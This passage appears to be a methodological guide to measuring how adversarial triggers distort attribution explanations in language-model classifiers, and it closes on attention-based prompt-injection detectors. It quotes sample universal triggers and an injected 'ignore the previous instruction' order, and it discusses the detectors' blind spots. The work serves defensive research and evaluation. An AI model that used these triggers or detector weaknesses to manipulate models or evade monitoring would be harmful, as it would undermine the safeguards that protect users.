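The most useful control is a random prefix with the same number of tokens as the trigger. It causes the same shift in positions, but nobody chose its words to fool the model. If random prefixes change the top token in 35 of the 100 reviews, the attacker's choice of words accounts for 25 of the trigger's 60 points. Drawing the tokens evenly from the whole vocabulary also makes the prefix more like a trigger, because most of the tokens will be rare, as trigger words tend to be. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) found in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* that the words of "zoning tapping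 fiennes" had an average frequency of 14 in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews.

The analyst should draw many random prefixes and average over them. Arockiaraj and colleagues include a baseline called "random triggers", but it can't serve as a control because it keeps the draws that damage the model most, which makes it a crude attack. Accuracy was 11.3% with the trigger it selected, "pointless sooooo lifeless".

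Yang and Liu report no random-prefix control, which leaves one of their suggestions untested. Their defence adjusts the model's internal vectors at test time, and it worked best against triggers when it adjusted only the lowest three layers. They suggest this may be because the lower layers carry more information about position and a trigger shifts the whole text. If so, the defence should also make the top token more stable behind random prefixes, and part of its benefit would be unrelated to adversarial content.

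A second control is a fluent, harmless prefix of similar length, such as "I watched this yesterday." It shows how much changes just because the model has more sensible text to read. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) describes a similar test that also used attributions to choose the words. Adding content-free phrases built from words with high attribution scores cut a question-answering model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases built from low-scoring words cut it only to 27.1%. In *FlipJev* (2026), a string found by search changed the model's decision on 43% of 264 new documents, while a neutral note changed none.

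A fluent prefix can still be harmful. Song and colleagues searched for natural-sounding triggers, and one of them, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%. Someone who hasn't seen how candidate prefixes affect the model should therefore choose several harmless ones.

Shuffling the trigger's words takes little extra work and helps separate the effect of the words from the effect of their order. Wallace and colleagues tested this on triggers that plant a false answer in a passage. Shuffling the words around the planted answer cut the success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, but for "where" questions only from 42.9% to 34.8%. The "why" trigger therefore depended on its exact word order, while the "where" trigger worked mostly through the words themselves.

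### Several triggers, new texts and a fair target

The remaining risk is that a trigger does well by luck. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 100 trillion three-token triggers, so the best one for a given set of texts will probably look somewhat better on those texts than on others. Wallace et al. and Song et al. therefore searched on one set of texts and measured the damage on another. For their accuracy figures, Yang and Liu searched on the test reviews and used one trigger per class. A lucky trigger would then affect every review in its class at once, which also matters for significance tests.

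Wallace and colleagues restarted their search several times and each run ended with a similar loss, so finding several effective triggers isn't difficult. Their effects can still differ a good deal. In the sentence-pair task, five one-word triggers were tested on a model that the search hadn't used, and they reduced its accuracy on neutral pairs from 83.04% to between 13.61% and 28.86%. A study that used only the strongest of the five would give quite a different impression from one that used only the weakest.

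A comparison of two systems can depend on which one the triggers were made for. Wallace and colleagues' trigger for "where" questions succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model used in the search, but between 5.9% and 9.4% on three others. If an analyst searches for triggers on an undefended system and tests them on a defended one, the defended system may look more stable simply because the triggers were made for the other system. It would be fairer to search on each system separately and test every trigger on both.

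### Meaningless text changes individual answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) in effect ran the random-prefix control without any attack. (This is a different group from the Workday researchers.) They made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words of three to eight random letters, and put these texts in front of questions from four benchmarks. Eight models answered up to 500 questions per benchmark. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts.

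Δᵢ is the share of correct answers to question i with the added text minus the share without it. The average of Δᵢ is the change in overall accuracy. The average of |Δᵢ|, which the paper calls instability, counts gains and losses alike. A third measure is the average loss among the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most.

With only 20 answers per condition, the last two measures would be above zero even if the added text did nothing. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang estimated this noise floor by drawing both conditions from the answers without added text, and subtracted it. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the observed instability was 6.5 points and the floor 2.2, which leaves 4.3. Results for five of the models on that exam, in percentage points:

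| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

With a random prefix, GPT-4.1 lost almost 20 points of accuracy on the worst tenth of questions but gained about as much on others, so its overall accuracy didn't change. Unchanged overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that a random prefix has no effect. The control has to use the same per-text measure as the attack.

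The affected questions were also specific to each model. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang split one model's answers into random halves, the two sets of Δᵢ had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so the pattern was fairly reproducible. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00. A control run on one model therefore can't replace a control run on another.

The length and type of the prefix also matter. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough for a measurable effect. But for GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens and only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000, so a control prefix much longer than the trigger would disturb different texts. Pseudo-words, random tokens, web pages and earlier questions with answers also affected partly different questions (average correlation 0.37 on MMLU-Pro), which is a reason to run both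 the random and the fluent control.

The study measured answers, not attributions, and most of its added texts were thousands of times longer than a three-token trigger. Its tests on smaller open models are closer to the classifiers discussed here because they measured the probability of the correct option directly, without sampling noise. With 1,000 tokens of added text, the average probability that the instruction-trained Gemma 4 12B gave the correct option fell by only 0.1 points, but its instability was 8.4 and the worst tenth of questions lost 40.7 points. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3, so a classifier that must answer immediately with a single token may be relatively unstable.

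### Adversarial and random edits at the same positions

Chan and colleagues built a tighter control for edits inside a text. They took 300 Wikipedia passages and randomly selected up to 5% or 30% of the token positions. At each position, a gradient-guided search looked for the replacement that most increased the model's prediction error, and kept the original token if no replacement increased it. The control put a random token everywhere the attack had replaced one, so the two edited versions differ only in the choice of new tokens.

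The results for the smallest GPT-2 model show how much of the damage would have happened without an attacker. Prediction error here is the average negative log-probability of the next token.

| Share of tokens edited | Clean text | Random tokens | Adversarial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.92 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 3.92 | 8.52 | 11.03 |

At 5%, random tokens alone caused an increase about 61% as large as the attack's, and at 30%, about 65% as large. The attack did more damage than the control in all six models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5), so the adversarial choice of tokens matters. Without the control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from that choice.

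The adversarial share also depends on the measure. With 30% of tokens edited, GPT-2's continuation differed from the clean version by 0.64 after the attack and by 0.57 after random edits, so random edits reproduced almost 90% of that effect. An analyst can't apply a share measured on accuracy or prediction error to a flip rate. A share measured with edits probably wouldn't hold for prefixes either, because replacing a token removes the original word, which does harm whatever the replacement is, whereas a random prefix leaves the whole review intact.

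## Measuring whether the top token stays the same

After choosing the attribution method, the output and the triggers, the analyst measures agreement in four steps. The analyst matches each token of the clean input to the same token in the attacked input, finds the top token in each input, checks whether the two are the same, and averages the results over many texts. The first step is the easiest to get wrong, and an error there usually makes a model look less stable than it is.

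### Comparing one pair

When a trigger of t tokens goes at the very front, matching takes a single subtraction. If the top token is in place c in the clean input and in place a in the attacked one, it has stayed the same when

a − t = c

In the invented scores for "this is so bad.", the top token is "bad" (place 4) in the clean input and "lifts" (place 1) in the attacked input. Subtracting 3 for the three trigger tokens at the start gives −2, which isn't the place of any clean token, so the pair counts as a change. If "bad" had stayed on top, in place 7, the subtraction would have given 4, which matches its place in the clean input. Subtracting 3 from a trigger token's place always gives zero or less, so any pair in which a trigger token ranks first counts as a change.

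Alternatively, the ranking can leave out the trigger and include only the review's own words. "Bad" then ranks first with 0.22, ahead of "so" with 0.10, so the top token has stayed the same. Someone studying on-screen highlights needs the version that includes the trigger, because the user would see "lifts" highlighted. Leaving the trigger out better shows whether it changed the order of the review's words or only ranked above them. Both versions use the same scores, so there is little reason not to report both.

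Some methods also give negative scores, and studies differ in how they rank them. Zhang and colleagues take the highest score, so a word that counts against the label can't come top unless every word does. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranks by size and ignores the sign. SHAP estimates how much each feature contributes on average across many combinations of the others. The difference matters when a trigger flips the label to "positive", because "bad" then probably counts against it. If "bad" scored −0.45 and "lifts" 0.30, ranking by size would keep "bad" on top and record a stable explanation, while ranking by the signed score would put "bad" last. The signed score is better for finding which word most supports the label.

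### Recognition of the Essential token

Yang and Liu's measure, Recognition of the Essential token (RoE), makes the same comparison at every position of the input. Write c(i) for the place of the top token when the model is at position i of the clean input, and a(i + t) for the place of the top token at the corresponding position of the attacked input. Then

RoE(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ a(i + t) − t = c(i) ]

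where m is the number of positions compared, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The trigger's length appears twice because the trigger moves both the position at which the model makes its prediction and the token that receives the score.

Here is an invented example for "this is so bad." followed by the marker, without the question. It leaves out the first position, where only one clean token is visible.

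| Last token read | Top token, clean (place) | Top token, attacked (place) | Attacked place minus 3 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | this (1) | this (4) | 1 | yes |
| so | is (2) | lifts (1) | −2 | no |
| bad | so (3) | so (6) | 3 | yes |
| . | bad (4) | bad (7) | 4 | yes |
| marker | bad (4) | lifts (1) | −2 | no |

Three of the five positions match, so the review scores 0.6. But only the marker's row concerns the label, and the top token changed in that row. An analyst who checked only the output position would score this review 0.

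cRoE, the score for a whole dataset, is the average of the reviews' scores, so each review counts equally whatever its length. Pooling all the positions instead can give a very different result. If a short review matches at 5 of 5 positions and a long one at 9 of 45, their average score is 0.60, but only 28% of all positions match.

Yang and Liu's formula, as printed, contains a small error. It adds up o − 2 comparisons, where o is the output position, but divides by o − 3, so a review whose top token never changes scores slightly more than 1 (1.125 if o is 11, and 1.02 if o is 53). This hardly affects a comparison of two systems on the same texts, because it inflates both systems' scores by the same factor on each text. It matters more for comparisons between datasets, because it inflates scores more for short texts than for long ones. Yang and Liu released their code, so anyone reproducing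 their figures can check which divisor it uses. For new work, the divisor should be the number of comparisons.

Early positions are a less obvious problem because few tokens are visible there. If the top token of the attacked input were picked at random, it would match with probability 1/(i + t) at position i, where t is the trigger length. For a 40-token text behind a three-token trigger, that is about 0.02 at the last position but about 0.06 on average over all positions. The trigger also makes up more of the visible input at early positions, including three of the four tokens visible at the first position of the text. Early positions can therefore raise or lower the average for reasons unrelated to the label. It would help to plot agreement against position, or at least to report the output position separately.

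Subtracting t also gives the wrong position for any token before the trigger, such as a start token or a token in a system prompt or a chat's fixed opening text, so a stable top token there is counted as a change. The comparison should subtract t only from positions after the trigger. Yang and Liu's tuned prefix also comes before the trigger, so code that numbers its ten vectors as positions needs the same exception.

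### Flip rate

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the top token changes. Zhang and colleagues define it for N pairs as

FR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ top(xᵢ) ≠ top(x̃ᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is the original text and x̃ᵢ the changed one. It equals one minus the agreement at the output position. It isn't one minus cRoE, which averages over all the other positions too.

Some of these flips happen because the model's answer changed, and a different answer may well deserve a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compute the flip rate only on pairs with an unchanged label. This has the further advantage that both explanations concern the same label, so the choice between explaining the predicted label and fixing the original one disappears. If s is the share of pairs with an unchanged label, the two rates are related by

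FR = s × FR(label unchanged) + (1 − s) × FR(label changed)

For the smaller Qwen model, Zhang and colleagues report that the top word changed in 14.7% of all cases and in 12.5% of cases where the label stayed the same. They also report that the label stayed the same in about 96% of cases, so the top word must have changed in roughly 70% of the cases where the label changed.

The restricted rate works well for typos, which rarely change the label, but much less well for triggers. With two possible labels, the label stays the same only if the model is right both times or wrong both times. On Yang and Liu's film reviews, the model is right on 5.05% of reviews with triggers and wrong on 7.52% of clean reviews, so at most about one pair in eight would keep the same label. Those pairs would also be unusual, since they include only reviews on which the trigger failed and reviews that the model had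 already misclassified without it.

For the same reason, comparing two systems by their restricted flip rates can mislead. The more robust system keeps its label on more texts, including difficult ones that the weaker system's rate leaves out. Using only the texts on which both systems kept their labels makes the comparison fairer, but shrinks the sample again. A study should report how many pairs it used to calculate the restricted rate.

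### Overlap and rank correlation

The top token is a coarse summary of a ranking. One common alternative compares the k highest-ranked tokens in each input, which form the sets A and B. The Jaccard overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Zhang and colleagues use Jaccard similarity with k = 5. Other studies, including *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* by Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, divide the number of shared items by k, which gives higher values. If four of the top five words are the same, this formula gives 0.80 and Jaccard gives 0.67, so figures from the two shouldn't be compared directly.

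Rank correlations use the whole ranking. Spearman's ρ depends on dᵢ, the difference between a word's two ranks, and Kendall's τ on how many pairs of words keep their order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both rank correlations run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. The trigger's tokens have no rank in the clean input, so the analyst has to drop them from the changed input's ranking and rank the remaining tokens again.

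A fifth measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to the top of the list. At each depth ℓ it takes the share A_ℓ of words that the two lists have in common among their first ℓ, then averages these shares with weights that shrink further down. The version that Hwang and colleagues use is

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(ℓ−1) A_ℓ + pⁿ, with p = 1 − 1/n

These measures can give opposite results. For example, suppose the clean ranking for the invented review "the plot is thin but the acting shines" is, from most to least important, "shines", "thin", "acting", "but", "plot", "is", the first "the", the second "the". Trigger A only swaps "shines" and "thin" in this ranking. Trigger B keeps "shines" first and reverses the order of the other seven words. The last column gives the average result for two unrelated rankings of eight words.

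| Measure | Trigger A | Trigger B | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top word (1 = yes) | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.98 | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.93 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

For trigger B, the rank differences are 0, 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and −6. Their squares add up to 112, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 672/504 = −0.33. Of the 28 pairs of words, the seven that include "shines" keep their order and the other 21 reverse, so Kendall's τ is (7 − 21)/28 = −0.5.

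Only trigger A changed the top token, but trigger B had a larger effect by every other measure in the table. A user who sees only one highlighted word would notice trigger A's effect and miss trigger B's. But the correlation of 0.98 under trigger A suggests that two words were nearly tied for the top, so the change of top word is weak evidence that the model treats the review differently.

In long texts, rank correlation gives too much weight to unimportant words. Most words in a 200-word review barely affect the label, and their order is largely noise, yet Spearman's ρ counts a swap between ranks 150 and 160 as much as a swap between ranks 1 and 11. The flip rate seems best as the main measure for highlights, with the top-k overlap reported beside it to show how many flips are near misses.

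Measures based on the size of the scores are less useful here, partly because a trigger dilutes every score. Hwang and colleagues also found that the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two sets of scores can be small even when the top-ranked features have changed substantially.

Kamath and colleagues raise a different objection, that the usual measures penalize tiny shifts in location. They studied image classifiers, where an attribution scores pixels. On two standard sets of small images, the top-k pixels before and after an attack overlapped by only about 40%. When they also counted a match with an adjacent pixel, the overlap rose above 90%. Under the usual measures, random noise could look as damaging as an attack designed to change the explanation.

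The equivalent for text would be to accept a move from "extremely" to "poor" in "extremely poor", since the highlight still falls on the same phrase. This is reasonable for highlights, but neighbouring words can suggest different reasons. A move from "not" to "bad" in "not bad" reverses the apparent reason. A tolerance of one word also makes accidental agreement much more likely. Two random picks from a five-word text match exactly 20% of the time, but are identical or adjacent 52% of the time. So the tolerant figure should only supplement the exact one.

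### What chance alone would produce

If both top tokens were random picks from n words, they would match with probability 1/n. That is 20% for a five-word text and 0.5% for a 200-word one, so 30% agreement is only a little above chance on very short reviews but far above it on long ones. If the trigger's t tokens can also rank first, the probability falls to 1/(n + t).

The real chance level is usually higher, because some positions rank first more often than others. Suppose the last word of a five-word review ranks first half of the time and the other four words share the rest equally. Two unrelated rankings would then agree on the top position 31% of the time. An analyst can estimate the chance level from the data by comparing the top position in each clean input with the top position in the attacked version of a different text of the same length. These mismatched pairs agree only because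 some positions tend to rank first regardless of the text.

The chance level of top-k overlap also depends heavily on text length. With k = 5, two unrelated rankings of ten words have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.35, compared with about 0.01 for 200 words. With five words or fewer, the overlap is 1 regardless of the attack.

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaces words with near-synonyms to change a model's explanation while keeping its label. It compares the top half of the words in each ranking, so unrelated rankings share 50% of them on average. It also reports Spearman's ρ, but sets every negative value to zero, on the grounds that a negative correlation makes no sense for this comparison and could lower the average.

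Clipping negative correlations to 0 raises the average for unrelated rankings from 0 to about 0.13 for ten words and 0.09 for twenty, because negative values no longer cancel the positive ones. Trigger B's −0.33 would become 0, the same as no relationship. Since the aim was to show how far an attack can lower the correlation, clipping makes the attack look milder than it was. Sinha and colleagues handled extreme values in short texts better by discarding sentences of one or two words, since ρ can only be 1 or −1 when there are two words.

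Some agreement on the top token is expected by chance, and methods that use random sampling may not agree perfectly even when the input stays the same. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP twice on the same model for one applicant whom the model had refused a loan. The three leading factors were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and loan length in the first run, but savings, the state of the current account and credit history in the second. The data were tabular rather than text, but LIME also relies on random samples, and the same check is easy to run. If two runs on the same clean text agree on the top word only 80% of the time, then 75% agreement between clean and attacked texts is little evidence that the attack had any effect. Hwang and colleagues compared all ten pairs from five runs, which gives a steadier estimate than a single repeat.

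### When the tokens don't line up

All of these measures require the analyst to know which token in the attacked input corresponds to which in the clean one. Even in the simple case of a trigger placed in front of a review, this matching can be difficult because the trigger puts a space before the review's first word, which can change how the tokenizer splits that word.

Suppose the tokenizer splits the first word of a review into two tokens at the start of the text but keeps it whole after a space. Adding a three-token trigger before the review then makes the input only two tokens longer. Subtracting 3 from each position in the attacked input moves every token after the first word one place too far left, so the code compares "bad" with the word before it. Agreement falls to almost zero even though no explanation has changed.

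The trigger can also change length. The search picks tokens, but the tokenizer may merge or split them when it processes the trigger as text. Inserting the token IDs directly avoids this, but an attacker who can only type text might be unable to produce that input. It is safer to count the trigger's tokens in the input the model received, and to match tokens by which characters of the text they cover.

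Edits inside a word cause similar problems, because a misspelt or unusual word often splits into more pieces. The usual remedy is to combine the pieces into one score per word, but the choice of rule for combining them can change which word comes top. For example, three pieces might score 0.40, 0.05 and −0.15. Their average is 0.10, their sum is 0.30, and the score with the largest absolute value is 0.40. A rival word scoring 0.20 would rank above this word under the average, but below it under the other two rules. Sinha and colleagues tried the average and the largest piece, and chose the largest because pieces with opposite signs dilute the average. For integrated gradients, the sum is better justified because it keeps the scores adding up to the change in the output. Leave-one-out needs no combining rule if it deletes whole words.

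Deleted words have no counterpart in the changed text. If a program deletes 20% of the words at random, it deletes the top word in about 20% of the texts, and each of those pairs counts as a change even if the rest of the ranking is stable. Zhang and colleagues delete 5%, 10% or 20% of the words. Deleting the top word could alone produce an average flip rate of almost 12% across these three levels. A study can report these pairs separately or rank only the words that appear in both versions.

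Zhang and colleagues' definition is also ambiguous. As printed, their formula compares the positions of the top words, not the words themselves. Deleting "is" from "this is so bad." would therefore count as a flip even if "bad" stayed the top word, because "bad" moves from position 4 to position 3. Their results don't settle whether the code works this way. For the two BERT-type models, the flip rate was 83.4% after word deletions but only about 3% after synonym replacements, which mostly leave every word in its position. That fits the literal reading. For the larger language models, however, the rate after deletions was only 19.8%, which is hard to explain under that reading because deletions in a long review move nearly every later word. One possible explanation is that ties were common in those models, since the rule of taking the leftmost word would then often put the top word in position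 1 in both versions. Comparing the words themselves would prevent the false flips, but it can't distinguish two occurrences of a word such as "the". Recording where each word moved is better than either method, and it is the only one that works for shuffled texts. Round-trip translation provides no such record, so the analyst has to match words by meaning or leave those texts out.

Off-by-one position errors also occur in published code. The Attention Tracker detector needs the start and end positions of the user's instruction and the untrusted data. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* describes two errors in the detector's public code. The code built the prompt as text, using a template that for many models already includes a start token. The tokenizer then added a second start token by default. This moved every later token one place to the right, but the code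 still used the old positions for the instruction and the data.

The tokenizer also added a start token each time the code measured the length of the instruction or the data, so both lengths were one too high. If the instruction should have been in positions 5 to 9, the doubled start token moved it to positions 6 to 10, and the code read positions 5 to 10. This shift affected Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Qwen2's template contains no start token, so only the lengths were wrong. The correction was to switch off the automatic start token in all three tokenizer calls.

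One extra token makes little difference to a long instruction, but it equals a third of the length of a three-token trigger. It can do much more damage if it is an attention sink. In agreement measurements, the doubled token would cancel out if both inputs in a pair contained it, but would make every comparison invalid if only one did.

Two quick tests catch most of these errors. The first is to run the whole procedure on pairs in which the "attacked" input is identical to the clean one. If the method involves no randomness, agreement must be exactly 1 and the flip rate exactly 0. The second test uses invented scores instead of running the model. Each clean token gets a random score, the same token in the attacked input gets the same score, and the trigger's tokens get scores below all the others. Agreement must again be exactly 1. A wrong divisor, a shifted start token or a first word that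 splits differently will produce some other number.

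## Measuring how much importance the attack text takes

Agreement measures whether an attack changed the top token, but not how much importance the attacker's words gained. Yang and Liu's Degree of Distraction (DoD) therefore tracks where a known trigger's tokens fall in the attribution ranking. Prompt injection detectors more often use a focus score, which compares attention on the user's instruction with attention on text that an outsider could have written.

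### Degree of Distraction

At each position after the trigger in the attacked input, the analyst ranks all visible tokens by attribution score, from 1 for the least important up to n for the most important, where n is the number of visible tokens. The analyst then takes the best rank that any trigger token achieved, divides it by n, and averages over positions:

DoD(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ (maxⱼ rᵢⱼ) / nᵢ

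Here m is the number of positions, nᵢ is the number of tokens visible at position i, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of trigger token j at that position. DoD is 1 if a trigger token ranks first at every position. cDoD is the average DoD over a dataset.

The invented example used earlier for agreement, "this is so bad." behind "lifts mates who", had "lifts" on top at two of five positions. Suitable ranks for the other three positions complete the example:

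| Last token read | Visible tokens | Best rank of a trigger token | Rank ÷ visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| so | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| bad | 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| . | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| marker | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.85. As with agreement, only the marker's row concerns the label.

DoD uses ranks, so it isn't affected by the rescaling that makes Yang and Liu's raw scores hard to compare, but it loses the size of the differences between scores. A trigger token that scores just above "bad" counts the same as one with nearly all the importance. DoD also counts only the highest-ranked trigger token, so it can't distinguish a trigger with one influential word from a trigger with three.

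### Indices and ranks

Yang and Liu's formula, as printed, has a flaw in the ranking step. It uses a single argsort, a common sorting function. According to the manual of NumPy, a numerical library for Python, argsort returns the indices that would sort an array. These are the places where the sorted values can be found, not the ranks of the tokens. Invented scores for five tokens show the difference, with places and ranks both counted from zero, as Python does:

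| | grades | lame | Invalid | beautifully | observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| One argsort | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Two argsorts | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The lowest score, 0.05, is in place 3, so the first argsort begins with 3. Its first three entries are the places of the three least important tokens, not the trigger's ranks. Code that takes their maximum gets 3, but the correct maximum is 4, the rank of "grades". Applying argsort again to this output produces the ranks. Yang and Liu's written description is clear enough that new work should follow it. The released code should show which version they ran for their published figures.

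Testing the code on random scores won't reveal this error, because both versions give the same result on average. A better test is to give one trigger token the highest score at every position and check that DoD reaches its maximum. That maximum is 1 if ranks start at one and slightly less if they start at zero.

Argsort gives tied tokens different ranks. A stable ascending sort gives earlier tokens lower ranks, so a trigger at the front ranks below every other token tied with it. If all 30 scores were zero, the best trigger rank would be 3, where 30 is the most important. Choosing the leftmost word as the top token when scores tie would put the same trigger first. Giving tied tokens their average rank avoids this contradiction.

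### The chance level of DoD

A DoD of 0.85 sounds like severe distraction, but a trigger would get a high score even if importance were random. Suppose the three trigger tokens take three random ranks out of n. The other n − 3 ranks then fall into four gaps: below the lowest trigger token, between the trigger tokens (two gaps), and above the highest. The gaps are equally long on average, so (n − 3)/4 tokens rank above the best trigger token. Its expected rank is

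n − (n − 3)/4 = 3(n + 1)/4

With 30 visible tokens this is 23.25, and dividing by 30 gives a chance level of about 78%. If ranks start at zero, it is about 74%. For a trigger of k tokens the expected best rank is k(n + 1)/(k + 1), so longer triggers have higher chance levels:

| Trigger length | 15 visible tokens | 30 visible tokens | 100 visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
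| 3 | 80.0% | 77.5% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 88.9% | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 93.9% | 91.8% |

A DoD of 90% would thus be well above chance for a three-token trigger and below chance for a ten-token one. In the worked example, the chance levels for five to nine visible tokens average 0.86, so the trigger's 0.85 is not evidence of distraction, even though "lifts" ranked first twice.

Two systems tested on the same texts with triggers of the same length have the same chance level, so the difference between their scores needs no correction. Comparisons between datasets or trigger lengths do. One option is to rescale the score so that chance is 0 and the maximum is 1:

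(DoD − chance) / (1 − chance)

With three trigger tokens and 30 visible tokens, a DoD of 0.90 becomes 0.56.

Random ranks are still a rough baseline, because models don't spread importance evenly over positions. Early tokens, for instance, may rank high as attention sinks. The random prefixes used as controls for agreement give a more realistic baseline. If random three-token prefixes have an average DoD of 0.84 and the trigger has 0.88, the attacker's choice of words explains only 0.04 of the excess over the random-rank value of 0.78. The other 0.06 comes from the prefix being at the front or looking out of place.

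### Attention Tracker and the focus score

DoD works only if someone has marked the attacker's tokens. A deployed agent has no such marks, but it usually has a record of which text came from its user and which from a web page or an email. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) use this division to detect prompt injection in *Attention Tracker*. They looked at the attention from the last token of the prompt. With harmless data, certain heads attended strongly to the original instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, attention in those heads moved to the injected one, a shift they call the distraction effect.

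Only some heads show the effect, so the first step is to find them. Hung and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 30 random sentences, paired them with the instruction to say a random word, and made an attacked version of each by appending an order to ignore the previous instruction and say something else. For each head they recorded the total attention on the instruction in both versions. They kept a head if

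(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that attention, N stands for normal data, A for attacked data, and k is 4 by default. For example, a head with a mean of 0.60 and standard deviation of 0.03 on normal data, and 0.30 and 0.04 on attacked data, passes because 0.48 is greater than 0.46. If the last standard deviation were 0.05, the head would fail.

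This rule is very strict, keeping only about 0.3% of the heads on Llama 3, or roughly three out of 1,024. Results on one set of injections (deepset) show that the selection matters a good deal. They are given in AUROC, a measure of detection explained below, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Heads used | AUROC | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.821 | 100% |
| k = 2 | 0.906 | 10.4% |
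| k = 3 | 0.985 | 2.1% |
| k = 4 | 0.986 | 0.3% |
| k = 5 | 0.869 | 0.1% |

The default setting is also the best one on this test set, so the main results might benefit from tuning. Any benefit is probably small, because the result for k = 3 is almost identical.

The focus score is the average attention on the instruction over the selected heads, and the detector flags an input whose score falls below a threshold. There are two versions of the formula. In the paper, each head contributes the sum of its attention on the instruction. The released code, as *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* points out, uses a ratio instead:

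FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

where A(I) is the head's attention on the instruction and A(D) its attention on the data. The ratio seems preferable because it leaves out the start token and the fixed wording of the chat template. Suppose a head puts 0.06 of its attention on the instruction, 0.02 on the data and the other 0.92 on the start token. If the start token's share rises to 0.96 and the other two halve, the sum falls from 0.06 to 0.03, but the ratio stays at 0.75. The user's instruction is no less prominent relative to the data than before.

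The focus score has a length problem similar to DoD's. If attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 20-token instruction would have a focus score of 20% next to 80 tokens of data, and about 1% next to 2,000. Hung and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 by lengthening the data. Attention on the instruction fell, but much more slowly than the length grew, so they considered the effect minimal. Their inputs were fairly short compared with what an agent reads.

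The score also varies between legitimate tasks. To proofread an email, the model must attend to the email. A detector that treats attention on data as suspicious needs a threshold that allows for this, and the right threshold may differ between tasks.

Hung and colleagues say the score adds no overhead, since the model computes attention weights anyway. But the optimised attention code in common use doesn't return the weights, and storing them takes memory. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that obtaining the weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. The detector needs only the last token's weights, so better code could avoid most of this increase.

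### From single messages to agents

Studies of these detectors report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Suppose three harmless inputs have focus scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and three attacks have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack has the lower, more suspicious score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks.

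AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it's convenient for comparing detectors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector will raise. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs. If one input in 1,000 contains an attack, then among 100,000 inputs the detector raises 90 correct alarms and almost 5,000 false ones.

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on single messages, using five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset. Two detectors that companies had trained on large collections of injections were less consistent. One scored 0.69 on the first benchmark and 0.90 on deepset, and the other scored 0.97 and 0.75. Hung and colleagues concluded that attention heads chosen using 30 synthetic sentences work across datasets and types of attack.

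*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* tested this conclusion on the same five models, after correcting the position errors in the code. Three of its four datasets involve agents or tools. In AgentDojo, the injection sits inside the output of a tool, such as a bank record, that the agent retrieves during a task. InjecAgent covers a range of tools, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on an email assistant. The study also proposes AttnDA, a classifier that uses the focus scores of all heads and gives each one a weight:

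w = (μ_attack − μ_harmless) / (σ²_attack + σ²_harmless)

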